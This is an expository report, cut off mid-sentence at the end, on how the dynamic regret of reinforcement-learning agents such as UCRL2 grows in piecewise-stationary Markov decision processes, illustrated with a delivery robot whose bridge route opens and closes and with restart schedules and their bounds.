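# How the regret of learning agents grows when a Markov decision process changes abruptly

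## The problem: an agent in a world that changes without notice

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, arrives in a new situation and acts again. Most of the theory assumes that the rules linking actions to rewards and new situations never change. In a piecewise-stationary Markov decision process, the rules instead stay fixed for a while, then switch abruptly, and nobody tells the agent when this happens or what is different.

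Many practical problems involve changes that come without notice. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) lists clinical treatment planning, real-time bidding, inventory management and traffic control. For inventory, *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio, 2026) gives the example of China's tighter export controls of 2025, after which 40% of European firms reported delays in obtaining export licences. A stocking rule learned the year before would have relied on data that no longer described the market. The theory concerns how much reward an agent loses when such changes occur, and how much of that loss a better algorithm could avoid.

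### States, actions and average reward

The standard model of a task without changes is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and A actions to choose from in each. Taking action a in state s yields a random reward between 0 and 1 with mean r(s, a), and moves the agent to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The distributions of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a stationary policy, the agent always follows the same rule for choosing an action in a given state, which here means taking the same action each time. At the start, the agent knows the states and actions but not r or p, and it learns about r and p only from the actions it takes.

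One example is a delivery robot with five states: home, a bridge, a near stretch of road, a far stretch of road, and the goal. At home it can set out for the bridge or for the road. In every other state its choice makes no difference, and it moves on to the next state. The bridge leads straight to the goal, while the road passes through both stretches first. At the goal the robot hands over a parcel, earns a reward of 1 and returns home. No other step gives a reward. A round trip takes three steps over the bridge and four by road.

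A policy's average reward is what it earns per step in the long run, which is 1/3 for the bridge and 1/4 for the road. The highest average reward any policy can reach is ρ*, and in a fixed MDP some stationary policy always reaches it. The average counts a reward the same however late it comes, whereas discounting, the common alternative, gives later rewards less weight. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, prefer the average for tasks such as robotics or scheduling work in a data centre, where a reward next month matters as much as one today.

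One more quantity appears in nearly every bound. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter D of an MDP:

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of min over policies π of E[steps to get from s to s′ under π].

In words, D is the expected travel time for the pair of states that is hardest to connect, using the fastest policy for each pair. The robot's diameter is 4, because to get from the bridge to the far stretch of road it has to pass through the goal, home and the near stretch. The diameter matters because an agent that tries a poor action may land in a bad part of the MDP and then need up to D steps to get back to a good one.

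### A world in segments

Suppose the bridge closes. A robot that drives onto it finds the far end shut and turns back, so the probability of moving from the bridge to the goal drops from 1 to 0. A robot following the bridge policy then shuttles between home and the bridge and earns nothing, so the road, which earns 1/4 per step, becomes the best choice.

A piecewise-stationary MDP consists of L ordinary MDPs, M₁ to M_L, and L − 1 change points. M₁ governs the rewards and transitions until the first change point, M₂ governs them until the second, and so on. At every change point, at least one mean reward or transition probability changes. L is the number of stationary segments. Many papers use the number of changes, L − 1, instead, and this report rewrites their formulas in terms of L.

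This report uses one numerical case throughout, with T = 1,000,000 steps divided into L = 10 segments of n = 100,000 steps each. For the robot, the bridge is open in the odd-numbered segments and closed in the others.

The robot can detect the bridge closing more easily than the bridge reopening. If it is using the bridge when it closes, the rewards stop within a few steps. But if it is using the road when the bridge reopens, nothing it observes changes. It keeps earning 1/4 per step when it could earn 1/3, and it can discover this only by trying a route it has learned to avoid.

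The switching bandit is an earlier, one-state version of this model. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and its choice has no effect on what it faces next. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, let the arms' reward distributions change abruptly at unknown times. Their examples were a radio user looking for a free channel and a website choosing which news stories to show. They found that policies designed for unchanging arms fail to track changes of the best arm. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*, followed their naming and called the version with many states a switching-MDP. This version is harder because transitions can change as well as rewards, and a bad action takes time to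 undo.

### Regret, and what to measure it against

Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with some benchmark. Dynamic regret uses a benchmark that moves with the world:

R(T) = Σ (ρ*(t) − r_t), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where r_t is the reward received at step t and ρ*(t) is the best average reward in the segment that step t belongs to. For the robot the benchmark grows by 1/3 per step while the bridge is open and by 1/4 while it is closed, which comes to about 291,667 over the million steps.

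Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy, chosen in hindsight and kept for the whole run. For the robot, that policy is to take the road, which earns 250,000 in total, compared with 166,667 for the bridge. The table compares the two measures, leaving out the few steps lost around each change point.

| Agent | Total reward | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best open route in every segment | 291,667 | −41,667 | 0 |
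| Always takes the road | 250,000 | 0 | 41,667 |
| Always takes the bridge | 166,667 | 83,333 | 125,000 |

A robot that never leaves the road has zero static regret, even though it ignores a faster route half the time. If two equally short routes closed in turn, the gap between the benchmarks would be larger, at T/6. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) makes the same point for bandits, where the gap between the best single action and the best changing sequence of actions can grow linearly with T. Dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, as *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) notes for the episodic setting described below. The two are equal if the best policy never changes.

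If rewards may change arbitrarily at every step, no algorithm can compete with the best changing policy on every possible sequence of rewards. Jaksch and colleagues point out that researchers in that setting therefore usually settle for a weaker benchmark, the best stationary policy. Low dynamic regret is a reasonable goal here only because changes are few enough for the agent to learn something between them.

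Dynamic regret has also been criticized as a measure. Jali and colleagues cite 2023 work by Liu and colleagues, who argued in the bandit setting that it causes too much exploration. A related proposal, predictive sampling, gives low priority to information that will soon be out of date. The objection is probably strongest when segments are short. In a segment of 100,000 steps, an agent that learns early which routes are open can use that knowledge for a long time.

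Papers also differ over the form of the moving benchmark. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) compares the agent with the highest expected reward that any time-dependent policy could collect in T steps. This is arguably a more natural target than one based on ρ*, which is a long-run average, because no segment lasts forever. The two benchmarks differ only by an amount of order LD, so the choice hardly matters when there are few changes. For the robot, that amount is about 40, out of nearly 300,000.

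Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, justify the ρ* benchmark for worlds that may also drift gradually. They prove that no policy can beat it by more than 4(D + 1)√((B_r + 2D·B_p)T), where B_r and B_p are the summed changes in the rewards and the transition probabilities over the whole run. This bound covers far more kinds of change but is much looser for abrupt ones. Each opening or closing of the bridge adds 2 to B_p, so nine changes give B_p = 18 and a bound of 240,000.

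Amiri and colleagues depart further from the usual definition of regret. They use the long-run average cost of the agent's current policy rather than the costs the agent actually incurs. Their definition therefore leaves out any extra cost in the steps just after the agent switches policy. Comparing their bounds with those for UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm on which most methods in this field build, therefore requires some care.

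### A frozen policy, and the first test of adaptation

Suppose the robot trains while the bridge is open, learns the bridge policy and then stops learning, as a system does when its developers fix its parameters before release. It then always takes the bridge. In each closed segment it earns nothing when it could have earned 1/4 per step, a loss of 25,000 each time and 125,000 over the whole run.

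The same arithmetic applies to any frozen policy π. If π earns an average of ρ(π) per step in the new segment and the best policy earns ρ*, the agent loses g = ρ* − ρ(π) per step until the segment ends, apart from a short transition at the start. The change is harmful whenever g is above zero, even if the agent's own reward doesn't fall. For example, when the bridge reopens, a robot whose frozen policy takes the road earns as much as before but loses 1/12 per step relative to the best policy.

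The regret of a frozen policy is linear in T because g does not shrink with time. If the robot's run is extended to ten million steps, still in ten segments, the bridge policy loses 1,250,000. The loss per step stays at 0.125, however much evidence of the closed bridge the robot's sensors collect.

An agent that adapts should do better than this, and researchers ask for at least sublinear regret, meaning that R(T)/T tends to zero. Over a long enough run, such an agent earns nearly as much per step as one that knows every change in advance. If regret grows like T^(2/3), for example, a run ten times as long has only about 4.6 times the total regret, so the regret per step falls by more than half.

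Passing this test guarantees little about any particular run, since constants can be large and T is finite. The test also assumes that L grows more slowly than T. If the bridge kept opening and closing every 100,000 steps, L would grow in proportion to T. An agent that had to relearn something after each change would incur new regret in every segment, so its total regret would also be linear in T. A good agent would then differ from a frozen one by losing less per step.

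### Three standing assumptions

The results in this field share the assumption, stated explicitly by Gajane and colleagues, that the states and actions stay the same throughout and only the rewards and transition probabilities change. The bridge can close, but the robot cannot gain a third route that wasn't among its original options.

The diameter must also be finite in every segment, and D in the bounds is then the largest of these diameters or an upper limit on them. This rules out traps. If a robot that drove onto the closed bridge stayed stuck there for the rest of the segment, it could lose up to 25,000 in reward from a single unlucky step, and it could not learn of the danger without running into it. Jaksch and colleagues consider a finite diameter necessary for any interesting regret bound. The assumption is easy to accept for a website that shows the wrong advertisement, but much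 harder to accept where some errors are irreversible.

Finally, the changes do not depend on what the agent does. Its actions influence which state it is in, but the change points and the new rules could have been written down before the first step. This is called an oblivious adversary. Without this condition, regret can be linear in T whatever the agent does. *Relax but stay in control* (2013) cites a simple counterexample by Yu and colleagues in which the opponent reacts to the states the agent visits. In the robot's case, an opponent could always close the route the robot has just entered and open the other. The robot would never deliver a parcel, even though one route was open at every moment. The model therefore excludes competitors who respond to a firm's prices and attackers who study a system's defences.

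### Continuing tasks and episodes

So far the robot has run in the continuing, or average-reward, setting, where the agent starts once and is never reset, and a change can come at any step. In the episodic setting, the agent acts in episodes of H steps, each beginning from a given starting state. In the version that Gerogiannis and colleagues use, changes occur only between episodes. Rewards and transitions may depend on the step h within an episode, but they do so in the same way in every episode of a segment. Dynamic regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference between the best policy's expected total reward from the starting state and that of the agent's policy.

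Here T usually counts episodes rather than steps, so the total number of steps is HT. But Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, had to convert an earlier episodic bound from steps to episodes before comparing it with their own.

The choice of setting can even change which policies are good. If we cut the robot's task into four-step episodes that each start at home, both routes deliver one parcel per episode while the bridge is open. The bridge then has no advantage, and always taking the road has no regret in any segment. In the continuing setting, the same policy has a regret of 41,667.

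Jali and colleagues consider the continuing setting harder because the environment may change after a single step, whereas in the episodic setting it stays fixed within each episode. This difference matters less when segments last 100,000 steps. The lack of a reset still matters, because an agent that enters a bad region must find its own way out, and the diameter D enters the bounds to account for the time this takes. In the episodic setting, the next episode resets the agent, and the episode length H plays much of the role of D.

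The episodic and continuing settings also differ in what information an algorithm needs beforehand. According to Wei and Luo, their method MASTER needs no information about the changes in the episodic setting, and its regret is of order √(LT) when other quantities are left out. In the continuing setting, it must be given either the largest diameter or the amount by which the world changes. Without either, their bound has an extra term of order T^(3/4). For T = 1,000,000 and L = 10, and ignoring constants, √(LT) is about 3,200 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, so the extra term is ten times the rest. Gerogiannis and colleagues have since reported an error in MASTER's regret analysis that they do not know how to fix, so these rates are in doubt even in the episodic setting.

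## How UCRL2 learns in a fixed world, and why a change defeats it

Jaksch and colleagues designed UCRL2 (short for "upper confidence bound for reinforcement learning") for an MDP that stays fixed. The agent is optimistic. It picks the MDP with the highest achievable average reward among all those that fit the data so far, and acts as if that MDP were the real one. If the real MDP is that good, the agent earns the best possible reward. If it isn't, the agent sees lower rewards or different transitions than it expected, and the new data rule out the mistaken MDP. This correction works only while the old data still describe the real MDP.

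### The steps of one episode

The agent knows the numbers of states and actions, and its designer picks a small number δ, the acceptable probability that the regret guarantee fails. UCRL2 runs in episodes, which are stretches of time during which the agent keeps to one policy. Unlike in the episodic setting, the environment does not reset between episodes.

When an episode starts at step t, the agent looks up N(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s since the run began. Its estimate r̂(s, a) is the average reward over those N(s, a) tries, and its estimate p̂(s′ | s, a) is the share of them that led to state s′. Both estimates give old and recent tries equal weight.

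Next come two confidence intervals for each pair of state and action. A candidate mean reward r̃ and candidate transition probabilities p̃ are compatible with the data if

|r̃(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ √( 7 log(2SAt/δ) / (2 max{1, N(s, a)}) )

Σ over s′ of |p̃(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √( 14 S log(2At/δ) / max{1, N(s, a)} ).

Both widths shrink like 1/√N, so halving them takes four times as many tries. The factor log t makes them grow again, very slowly, for actions the agent has stopped taking. The transition interval is wider because it has to cover a whole distribution over S next states. For the delivery robot at step 100,000, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 tries of an action, the reward interval extends 0.08 to either side of the estimate, and the transition interval allows a total deviation of 0.33. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in this measure, so the transition interval excludes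 nothing until the robot has tried the action about 280 times.

An MDP is plausible if it satisfies both conditions for every state and action. Jaksch and colleagues prove that at step t the real MDP falls outside the plausible set with probability below δ/(15t⁶). These probabilities add up to less than δ over a run of any length.

The agent now needs the best policy for the best plausible MDP, and it finds both together by extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration computes u_i(s), the highest total reward the agent can expect from i steps starting in state s, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The extended version also picks the most favourable plausible rewards and transitions as it goes:

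u₀(s) = 0,

u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of { r̃(s, a) + max over plausible p of Σ p(s′) u_i(s′) },

where r̃(s, a) is now the top of the reward interval. The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but it has a simple solution. The algorithm adds half the permitted deviation to the probability of the state with the highest u_i and takes the same amount away from the states with the lowest. If the robot's data put the chance of getting from the bridge to the goal at 0.7, and the interval permits a deviation of 0.2, the calculation uses 0.8. One round takes on the order of S²A operations.

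The iteration stops when the amounts that one more step adds to u in any two states differ by less than 1/√t. These amounts are then close to ρ̃, the average reward the chosen policy would earn in the chosen MDP. No policy in any plausible MDP earns more than ρ̃ + 1/√t.

The agent follows this policy until the episode ends, which happens when it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, or when it tries an action in a state for the first time. Because these counts cannot double often, there are at most SA·log₂(8T/SA) episodes in T steps. For the robot, with S = 5 and A = 2, that means at most 196 policies in a million steps.

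### Why the regret stays small

The proof that this works has three main parts, and each helps explain what a change does. Jaksch and colleagues outline the proof for known rewards in the conference version of their paper, because unknown rewards add only smaller terms.

As long as the real MDP is in the plausible set, its best average reward ρ* exceeds the agent's optimistic forecast ρ̃ by at most 1/√t. The agent's regret per step is therefore at most ρ̃ minus the reward it actually earns, plus 1/√t. This lets us bound the regret without knowing ρ*, by bounding how far the forecast exceeds the actual reward.

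The forecast is too high mainly because the chosen MDP has transitions that are too favourable, and this matters only to the extent that some states are worth more than others. The span of the values, meaning the largest u_i(s) minus the smallest, is at most the diameter D. Suppose state x were worth over D more than state y. An agent in y could reach x in at most D steps on average and then continue as if it had started there. Each step's reward is at most 1, so the agent would lose at most D in expected reward on the way, and y would be worth at least u_i(x) − D, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires the real MDP to be plausible, because only then can the optimistic calculation use the real routes between states.

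Each try of a pair therefore adds at most about D times the width of its transition interval to the regret. If the agent recomputed the widths after every try, the widths over N tries of one pair would add up to about √(S log T) times the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is roughly 2√N. UCRL2 recomputes them only between episodes, but the doubling rule keeps the count it uses at no less than half the current one, so the constant rises only from 2 to √2 + 1. With SA pairs and T tries in all, the total of these sums is largest when the agent spreads its tries evenly, which gives (√2 + 1)·√(SAT). Multiplying by D and √(S log T) gives a regret of order DS√(AT log T). Random fluctuations in the visited states add about D√T, and each new episode adds at most D.

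With all constants in place, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T above 1,

R(T) ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

With the bridge open, the robot can lose at most 1/3 per step, but the bound's constants are so large that for δ = 0.05 it drops below T/3 only after about 180 million steps. The bound is useful because it grows slowly with T, so a run ten times as long has a bound only a little more than three times as high. Jaksch and colleagues also show that if the best policy beats the second best by a fixed margin g, the expected regret grows only like D²S²A·log(T)/g.

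They also prove a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm. For any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20·log_A S and any T of at least DSA, there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). This MDP joins about S/2 copies of a block with two states, a poor one that gives reward 0 and a rich one that gives reward 1. In the basic block, the agent moves between the two with probability 4/D per step, whatever it does. In one of the poor states of the full MDP, however, one action has a slightly better chance, 4/D + η, of reaching the rich state. Identifying this action takes on the order of 1/(Dη²) tries of each candidate. If η is about √(SA/(DT)), T steps are too few to test them all, and missing the good action adds about ηD to the regret per step, or about √(DSAT) in total.

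Apart from constants and logarithms, UCRL2's bound exceeds this limit by a factor of √(DS). The algorithm in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) was the first to remove this factor from the rate, but it is impractical to compute and needs prior knowledge of the MDP. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that reaches the optimal rate without such knowledge once T exceeds about h²S³A, where h ≤ D is the span of the optimal values. An efficient method from 2024 needed h¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps to reach that rate.

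### Stale data

All of this assumes that the N(s, a) observations behind an estimate come from one distribution. After a change, the estimate mixes observations from the old distribution and the new one. Cheung and colleagues write that UCRL2 and its bandit counterpart UCB "quickly deteriorate" once the historical data become obsolete. A short calculation shows how bad this can get.

Take a single state with two actions. The agent has tried its favourite n times at a mean reward of 0.8, while the alternative pays 0.5. Then the favourite drops to 0.2. After m further tries, its pooled average is

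(0.8n + 0.2m) / (n + m),

which equals 0.5 when m = n. The agent must take the bad action as often as it took the good one before its own estimates favour the alternative. Each of these tries costs 0.3, so the loss is about 0.3n. If the agent used the favourite throughout a segment of 100,000 steps, the average reaches 0.5 just as the next segment ends, after a loss of 30,000.

The size of the drop does not affect this total, provided the segment is long enough. If the agent tried the favourite n times while its mean was μ, the mean then falls to μ′, and the alternative's mean is b, the favourite's average takes n(μ − b)/(b − μ′) further tries to reach b. Each of these tries loses b − μ′, so the total loss is n(μ − b), the number of old tries times the favourite's old lead. A bigger drop pulls the average down in fewer tries, but each try loses more. The loss after a change therefore grows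 in proportion to the agent's earlier experience, even though long experience makes its choices more reliable in a fixed world.

The same happens when transitions change. Suppose the robot has spent a whole segment on the open bridge, crossing it 33,333 times, and then the bridge closes. If p is the estimated chance of getting across, the bridge policy's estimated average reward is p/(2 + p), because a successful round trip takes three steps and a failed one takes two. This estimate falls to the road's 1/4 when p reaches 2/3, after 16,667 failed crossings. By then the robot has spent 33,333 steps on failed crossings and lost 8,333 in reward. A frozen policy would lose more, 25,000 in the same segment, but a person would conclude that the bridge was closed after far fewer failed attempts than the robot needs.

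At that moment, UCRL2 estimates from its data that the bridge lets the robot across at random two times out of three, which was never true. With 50,000 observations, the confidence interval allows a total deviation of only about 0.15 from this estimate, which excludes both the open bridge and the closed one. The real MDP left the plausible set at the first step after the change, and the guarantee with probability 1 − δ no longer applies. The optimistic forecast may still lie above ρ*, as it does here, but the confidence widths no longer limit how far above.

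The bound on the span can fail too. Cheung and colleagues prove that an MDP estimated from W steps of mixed data can have a diameter of order W, even if every MDP that generated the data has a small diameter. Mixing data from two well-connected worlds may make some states look almost unreachable.

Garivier and Moulines observed the effect of stale data in a simulation with three arms and 10,000 steps. The first arm's mean reward was always 0.5 and the second's was always 0.3. The third's was 0.4, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it was 0.9. UCB-1, the standard bandit algorithm, switched to the third arm very quickly when it improved, because it had rarely tried that arm and the arm's confidence interval was still wide. When the arm got worse again, UCB-1 took a very long time to return to the first one. By the formula above, an average of about 2,000 rewards at 0.9 falls to 0.5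 after about 8,000 more at 0.4, but only 5,000 steps remained.

Optimism reduces the effect somewhat, because the agent compares the tops of the intervals rather than the averages, and the rarely tried alternative has a wider interval. In the example with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, an agent that used UCRL2's intervals but, unlike UCRL2, made a new choice at every step would lose about 24,000 in the second segment instead of 30,000.

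### How the doubling rule locks in an old policy

An episode ends only when some count has doubled, so it can last as long as the entire run before it. Jaksch and colleagues use this fact in their proof, where it is harmless. If the world changes just after an episode starts at step 100,000, the agent may follow its outdated policy until step 200,000, whatever rewards it receives.

In the two-action example with δ = 0.05 and no random noise, UCRL2 tries the alternative 512 times and the favourite 99,488 times during the first segment, for a total regret of about 150. With one state, each episode repeats a single action until its count doubles, so the counts between episodes are powers of two. The episode under way when the segment ends began when the favourite's count was 65,536, and it will end at 131,072.

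At step 100,000, the favourite's average reward drops to 0.2. The agent keeps taking it for another 31,584 steps, until the episode ends. When the agent recomputes its policy, the favourite's pooled average has fallen to 0.66, and the agent switches to the alternative, which is now the better action. Trying the alternative 1,536 times narrows its confidence interval until the top lies just below the top of the favourite's. The agent then returns to the favourite, which still looks better on the pooled data, and begins an episode of 131,072 steps that runs well past the end of the segment. The agent's regret in the second segment is about 29,500, nearly 200 times that of the first.

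Long episodes can cause problems even in a fixed MDP. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, studied what happens when an optimistic algorithm drops an optimal policy to test a worse one. In their experiments with KLUCRL, a close relative of UCRL2 with tighter intervals, these tests grew longer as the run progressed. They proved that under the doubling rule, when a test begins late in the run, the regret over the next T steps grows in proportion to T. The result covers UCRL2 and most of its successors. The overall regret bound still holds because the tests become rarer as they get longer.

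They propose ending an episode when a count has grown by a factor of 1 + f(t), where f shrinks over time, for example f(t) = 1/√t. At step 100,000, an agent that nearly always takes the same action would then reconsider after about 316 more tries instead of up to 100,000. Under some technical conditions, the regret after the start of a test falls from order T to order log T, while the worst-case bound for the whole run stays of order DS√(AT log T). *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) makes a milder change, ending the episode when the relative growth of all the counts sums to more than 1. For a robot shuttling between home and a closed bridge, two counts grow at once, so this rule would halve the longest possible episode.

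Neither paper addresses changing MDPs, and shorter episodes solve only part of the problem. An agent that reconsiders its policy every few hundred steps still relies on data pooled from before and after the change. In the two-action example, it would lose about 24,000 instead of 29,500.

### The neglected action

In the examples so far, the action the agent was using got worse, so it saw evidence of the change at every step, even if it was slow to use it. When an action the agent has given up on becomes the best one, it sees no evidence of the change unless it tries that action again. This happens when the bridge reopens while the robot is using the road, which adds 8,333 to the robot's regret over a segment.

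Here the proof fails at its first step. The confidence interval for the neglected action is computed from old tries, so the plausible set contains no MDP in which that action is as good as it is now. The forecast ρ̃ can therefore lie below ρ*. If the agent earns what it forecasts, it has no reason to explore, even though its optimism was supposed to guarantee exploration.

In a fixed world, a good algorithm should neglect bad actions. Jaksch and colleagues prove that UCRL2 spends at most 34²·D²S²A·log(T/δ)/g² steps in episodes whose average regret exceeds g. Boone and Gaujal show that, under their conditions, the number of times KLUCRL tries any state-action pair outside the optimal policies grows at most like log t. Low regret here means rare exploration, because every try of a bad action loses reward.

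Garivier and Moulines turned this into a lower bound for bandits. Suppose a policy tries a certain poor arm only about log T times in a fixed world. If the run is divided into about log T blocks of length T/log T, the policy tries that arm only about once in a typical block. If the arm becomes the best during one such block and then reverts, the policy will probably not detect the change, and it loses a constant amount per step for the whole block. In general, they prove that the regret in the changed world is at least of order T divided by the regret in the fixed one, so the bound rises as the fixed-world regret falls. The standard UCB algorithm has regret of order log T in a fixed world, so two changes can raise its regret to the order of T/log T. For a million steps that is about 72,000, leaving out constants.

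The doubling rule makes UCRL2 neglect the alternative for even longer. In the two-action example without any change, UCRL2 has tried the alternative 1,024 times by about step 132,000. It will try it again only when the factor log t has widened the alternative's confidence interval enough, which after 1,024 tries takes until after step 3 billion. If the alternative's mean rose from 0.5 to 1 at step 200,000, the agent would not discover this within its million steps, and it would lose 0.2 per step for as long as the improvement lasted.

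Boone and Gaujal's rule does better in this case because it spreads the tries out instead of bunching them into a few long tests. Because of the intervals, the agent then tries the alternative once more about every 0.026t steps, which is 5,100 steps at step 200,000 and about 23,000 at step 900,000. A single high reward would be enough to make it try the action again. But since the wait grows with t, an agent that has been running longer takes longer to discover an improvement elsewhere. Some later algorithms therefore add probing, deliberately taking actions that look poor.

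An agent that knew the change points could avoid both kinds of loss by deleting its data at each one. This would remove the old averages and make every action look promising again. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses such an agent, an oracle version of UCRL2, as a baseline in its experiments. Within each segment of length n = T/L, the fixed-MDP bound applies and is of order DS√(An), up to logarithms. Summing over the L segments gives DS√(LAT). For L = 10, this is about 3.2 times the bound for a single fixed MDP over the same million steps.

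## Restarting on a fixed schedule

An agent that doesn't know the change points can delete its data on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. Jaksch and colleagues proposed this in the paper that introduced UCRL2. At each restart, the agent sets all its counts to zero and runs UCRL2 from the beginning. This removes averages from earlier segments and ends any outdated policy that the doubling rule would otherwise keep in place. It also gives the agent a reason to try neglected actions again, because it no longer has any data on them. However, most restarts discard data that are still correct, so the agent has to learn the same things again.

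### How long to wait between restarts

Suppose the agent restarts every τ steps, which divides the run into T/τ blocks. If the MDP changes during a block, the proof counts the whole block as lost. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this costs at most τ per block, and with L − 1 change points the total is less than Lτ. In every other block the MDP stays fixed, and the bound for a fixed MDP limits the regret to c√τ, where c is of order DS√A up to logarithms. Over T/τ blocks that adds up to at most cT/√τ, so

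R(T) ≤ Lτ + cT/√τ.

As the block length τ grows, the first term increases and the second decreases, so their sum is smallest at τ = (cT/2L)^(2/3). If we leave out constants and take τ = (T/L)^(2/3), both terms equal L^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For a million steps in ten segments, the agent restarts every 2,154 steps, which gives 464 blocks and a regret of order 21,500.

In the two-action example, the favourite's reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2 while the alternative's stays at 0.5. Without restarts, UCRL2's regret is about 150 in the first segment and 29,500 in the second. If it restarts every 2,154 steps, it tries the worse action 256 times in each block without a change, which adds 77 to the regret. Over 100,000 steps, these blocks add about 3,600. The block in which the favourite drops adds at most 650. Restarts therefore make the first segment's regret more than 20 times as large, but they cut the total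 for both segments from nearly 30,000 to less than 8,000.

### A schedule for runs of unknown length

The period (T/L)^(2/3) depends on T, and a designer often doesn't know how long the agent will run. Jaksch and colleagues therefore let the blocks grow. Suppose that the MDP changes at most L − 1 times in T steps and that its diameter never exceeds D. If UCRL2 restarts at steps ⌈i³/L²⌉ for i = 1, 2, 3, …, each time with confidence parameter δ/L², then with probability at least 1 − δ

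R(T) ≤ 65·L^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)).

Ortner and colleagues restate this theorem with L as the number of changes, so their version has (L + 1)^(1/3).

Spacing the restarts by cubes makes the blocks grow at the right rate throughout the run. Block i lasts about 3i²/L² steps. By step t the agent has restarted about L^(2/3)·t^(1/3) times, so the current block lasts about 3(t/L)^(2/3) steps, which is three times the period a designer would choose for a run of length t. With L = 10, the blocks last about 300 steps around step 10,000 and about 6,400 steps around step 1,000,000.

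The proof follows the calculation for a fixed period. In the worst case, the changes fall in the last L blocks, which are the longest. These blocks contain about 3L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) steps, and after including rounding and smaller terms, Jaksch and colleagues bound the loss in these blocks by 7L^(1/3)·T^(2/3). In a block of T_i steps without a change, the regret is at most 34√3·DS·√(T_i·A·log(T/δ)) by the bound for a fixed MDP, where the factor √3 accounts for the stricter confidence parameter.

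The last step is to add up the square roots of the block lengths. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square roots of k numbers that sum to T add up to at most √(kT). There are at most L^(2/3)·T^(1/3) blocks, so the square roots of their lengths add up to at most L^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The constant 34√3 is about 59, and the loss from changes raises it to 65.

The confidence parameter is δ/L² because the confidence intervals can fail after each restart. For the first L²/3 blocks, the proof uses only that each lasts at least one step, which limits the failure probability to δ/(4L²) per block and δ/12 in total. Later blocks are long enough that the failure probability shrinks quickly from one to the next, and the sum over all blocks stays below δ.

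The schedule does not depend on D, S or A, so the regret bound includes the full factor DS√A. A designer who knew the diameter could instead use the period (cT/2L)^(2/3), which would reduce this factor to (DS√A)^(2/3).

### What a wrong guess of L costs

With growing blocks, the designer does not need to know T but must still supply L. The table shows what happens in the numerical case if the designer assumes a different value of L, with a fixed period and constants omitted.

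| Assumed L | Period τ | Blocks with a change, Lτ | Relearning, T/√τ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 10 (correct) | 2,154 | 21,500 | 21,500 | 43,000 |
| 100 | 464 | 4,600 | 46,400 | 51,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Guessing k times too many changes multiplies the regret from relearning by k^(1/3) and divides the regret from changes by k^(2/3). A guess ten times too high raises their sum by less than a fifth, while a guess ten times too low more than doubles it. It therefore seems safer to guess high, but only if relearning adds about √τ regret per block. For UCRL2 it can add far more, and then longer blocks and lower guesses do better than the table implies.

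For any fixed guess of the number of segments L, the regret bound still grows as T^(2/3), but a wrong guess makes it grow faster with L. An agent that always assumes L = 1 has a bound of order L·T^(2/3), so ten times as many segments make the bound ten times as large, compared with about twice as large for an agent that knows L.

### The gap to an oracle

The oracle version of UCRL2, which restarts exactly at the change points, has regret of order √(LT) when all L segments have the same length. The rate is no worse for unequal segments, because √n₁ + … + √n_L is at most √(LT) for any segment lengths n₁, …, n_L, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

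Dividing the rate for scheduled restarts by the oracle's rate gives

L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) / √(LT) = (T/L)^(1/6).

In the numerical case, the regret rates are about 21,500 for the scheduled agent and 3,160 for the oracle, so not knowing the change points raises the rate by a factor of 6.8. This is because the scheduled agent starts learning from scratch 464 times and the oracle only ten times, and the regret from learning grows with the square root of the number of starts.

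The ratio of the regret with scheduled restarts to the oracle's regret depends only on the average segment length T/L, and it grows slowly: segments must be a million times longer for it to increase tenfold. Scheduled restarts therefore do worst relative to the oracle when changes are rare, because most of the relearning is then wasted. Jaksch and colleagues note that earlier bandit algorithms had already reached the rate √(LT) without an oracle, up to logarithmic factors.

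### When the bounds become informative

No agent can lose more than T in T steps, so a regret bound above T gives no information. Take an MDP with five states, two actions and a diameter of 5, and let δ = 0.05. The bound for UCRL2 in a fixed world falls below T after about 29 million steps. For the restarted version, the condition is

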